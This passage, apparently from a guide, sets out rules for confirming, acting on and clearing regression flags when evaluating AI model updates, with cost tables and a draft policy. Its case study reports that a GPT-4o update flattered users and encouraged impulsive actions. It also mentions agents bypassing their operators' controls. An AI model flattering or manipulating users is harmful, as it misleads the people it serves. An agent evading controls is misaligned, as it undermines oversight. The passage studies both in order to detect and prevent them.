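Reversible steps suit preliminary flags because the evaluator can undo them if the follow-up finds nothing. Whether to return users to the old version at this stage is a close decision. If only 5% of updates caused real regressions, a preliminary flag would mean a 40% probability that the regression is real, and the evaluator should wait for the follow-up. A public announcement is hard to take back, so the evaluator should first run the checks for a faulty judge or harness, even when the flag is confirmed.

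An action may prevent only part of the harm a regression causes. If limiting access would prevent only half of the harm, M is half as large. F should also include any harm to safety from the delay, because holding back a new version keeps the old one in use. If the new version fixes a security hole, a false alarm could be quite harmful.

### Acting before the follow-up or after it

The case for acting before the follow-up is that a deployed system can do harm while the evaluator waits, and the follow-up may never happen. The next table compares three policies over 1,000 updates, 100 of which are 2 points worse. A needless action counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a regression that nobody acts on counts as a loss of 10.

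| Policy | Needless actions | Regressions without action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every preliminary flag | 45 | 36 | 405 |
| Act only after a 1,000-prompt follow-up confirms the flag | 2 | 59 | 592 |
| Act only after a 4,000-prompt follow-up confirms the flag | 2 | 37 | 372 |

Waiting for a small follow-up is the worst of the three options, because it misses 23 regressions to avoid 43 needless actions. Waiting for a large one has the lowest total in the table, but that total leaves out the harm done during the wait. Suppose each version is in use for 30 days and harm builds up evenly. A two-day wait on the 63 confirmed regressions then adds 42 units, which brings the total to 414, slightly more than for acting on every flag.

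Holding the version during those two days avoids most of that loss. It also means 45 short holds on unchanged versions, which add about 3 units and bring the total to about 375. These figures leave out the cost of the tests, but they support a temporary hold followed by a large follow-up.

The main argument against acting first is that people learn to ignore alarms. If 1% of updates are real regressions, nearly nine in ten preliminary flags are false, and staff who have seen false flags delay several releases have good reason to discount the next one. If they came to ignore one flag in ten, acting on preliminary flags would catch 58% of 2-point regressions, fewer than the 63% that a 4,000-prompt follow-up would confirm. Frequent holds also give developers a reason to push for a looser rule or to test less often.

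An automatic hold with a short deadline answers much of this objection, because nobody has to argue for the hold and everyone knows when it is due to end. It works less well if follow-ups often run late, since a two-day hold can last for weeks.

### How OpenAI weighed testers' concerns about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

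The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
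- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

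The testers had in effect raised a preliminary flag, and the favourable tests could not settle it. A favourable result is evidence against a problem only if the test tends to give worse results when the problem exists. An evaluation that does not measure sycophancy gives much the same result whether or not the model is sycophantic, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The user trial may even have favoured a sycophantic model, because people often like agreeable answers. The flag was still unresolved when OpenAI released the model.

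A vague concern can justify a short delay. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of versions with a serious behavioural problem and 20% of the others. Their unease then triples the odds of a serious problem, raising a 10% probability to 25%. That is above the 9% threshold for a temporary hold, during which OpenAI could have written a test for the behaviour that bothered the testers. The potential harm was large because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

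The testers' warning probably looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI's account leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and without that figure nobody can calculate how much weight their concerns deserved.

OpenAI responded quickly once the problem was visible. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, as a fast, partial fix until it could restore the previous version. It began that slower rollback on Monday and finished in about 24 hours.

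The company also added tests for sycophancy to its approval process and promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when user trials look good. The account includes no threshold for how strong such a concern must be, so the decision still rests on judgement.

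### When to clear a flag

A rule also has to state when a flag ends, or old flags will pile up and holds will last indefinitely. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* (Sahakyan and Elvevåg, 2026) gives an example from medicine, a program called PRISM that monitors older people's memory scores. It raises a flag when a person's scores are probably declining and have fallen below that person's own expected level. Strong evidence can raise a flag after one visit, but weaker evidence has to persist over consecutive visits.

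If a flag rests on a single visit, PRISM clears it after one clear visit. A flag based on sustained evidence needs two clear visits in a row, on the reasoning that stronger evidence of decline calls for stronger evidence of recovery. In the larger of the study's two groups, visits are two years apart, so two clear visits take about four years.

In the smaller group, the researchers turned off clearing because doctors' diagnoses there seldom reversed. PRISM had flagged 68% of people with lasting decline in the larger group by the time their cognitive status worsened, and 56% in the smaller one. These figures are for the whole program, so they do not show whether two clear visits work better than one.

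Among AI systems, PRISM's rule applies most directly to a deployed service, which can recover from a regression. Only better evidence can clear the flag on a frozen version, because the version itself doesn't change.

An evaluator also has to define what counts as a clear test. The absence of a new flag in a 1,000-prompt test is weak evidence against a regression. It is better to require that the test's 90% interval rule out a drop as large as the margin. With 4,000 prompts, the measured drop would have to be below 1.2 points.

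| Condition for clearing | Clears a 2-point regression that is still there | Clears a system that is back to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-prompt test without a flag | 36% | 95% |
| Two such tests in a row | 13% | 90% |
| One 4,000-prompt test that rules out 2 points | 5% | 99% |
| Two such tests in a row | 0.25% | 98% |

Requiring a system to pass two large tests before its flag is cleared almost never lets a real regression through, and it seldom delays a system that has recovered. The tests should run on different days, in case the fault comes and goes.

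### What official guidance says about repeats and uncertainty

Official guidance covers measuring uncertainty in more detail than responding to a lower score. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, issued *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The guide describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

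Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items, and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. But the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own work. They also want evaluators to stop presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability. Five runs can reveal inconsistent behaviour, but they would usually miss a rare failure.

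In a separate publication, *New Report*, NIST warns that common statistical methods for analysing benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a statistical model of item difficulty and other sources of variation could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every version, and choosing the number of items and trials to balance statistical power against the budget. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A regression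 test has a different aim, so the evaluator should keep prompts and settings fixed.

The guide explicitly excludes interpreting results, so it offers no rule for confirming a regression. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, which make up much of a safety suite.

The closest thing to a rule for clearing a flag is in US guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, which covers agents that bypass their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the ten voluntary practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming that it is contained before agents resume work. The practices address incidents that have already happened, whereas a regression flag usually concerns a change in a failure rate.

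### A written rule for the running example

An evaluator could adopt the following rule before the first test. The time limits are judgements, and the numbers are based on the assumptions of a 10% flip rate and no extra noise between runs.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed, approved reference version. Run it again in every test, with the same prompts, judge and settings as the current version. |
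| Margin | 2 points, or 20 more failures per 1,000 prompts. |
| First test | Run 1,000 prompts on both versions. Raise a preliminary flag if the drop exceeds 1.6 points. |
| Action on a preliminary flag | Hold the release. If the version is already in use, limit access to it. Save a copy of the version. |
| Follow-up | Run 4,000 new prompts on both versions within two days, in four batches on different servers. Judge the follow-up on its own. |
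| Confirmed flag | The drop in the follow-up exceeds 0.8 points. Look for faults in the test, then cancel the release or return users to the reference version. If the drop is below 1.2 points, a named manager may approve the release in writing. |
| Unconfirmed flag | The drop is 0.8 points or less. End the hold and record the estimate. |
| Unresolved flag | The follow-up is missing, invalid or too small to decide. Keep the hold, record the reason and try again on the same version. After seven days, a named manager decides and gives written reasons. |
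| Patched version | Treat it as a new version, starting with a first test. Leave the original flag unresolved. |
| Clearing a confirmed flag on a deployed service | Require two 4,000-prompt tests in a row, on different days, each with a drop below 1.2 points. |
| Severe failures | Have a person verify each one, and count them separately from the overall score. |
| Concerns from testers or users | Treat a credible concern as a preliminary flag, and run a test that measures the behaviour in question. |

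The follow-up is large enough that every complete result settles the flag. If the measured drop is 0.8 points or less, the interval extends to at most about 1.6 points, so a result that doesn't confirm the flag also rules out a 2-point regression. About 2,700 prompts would be enough for this at a 10% flip rate, and 4,000 are enough for flip rates up to almost 15%.

As calculated earlier, this rule has a false alarm rate of 0.25% and 63% power to detect a 2-point regression if every follow-up takes place. Lowering the first threshold to 0.95 points would raise the power to 85%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 0.9%, and the evaluator would have to hold about one in six unchanged versions.
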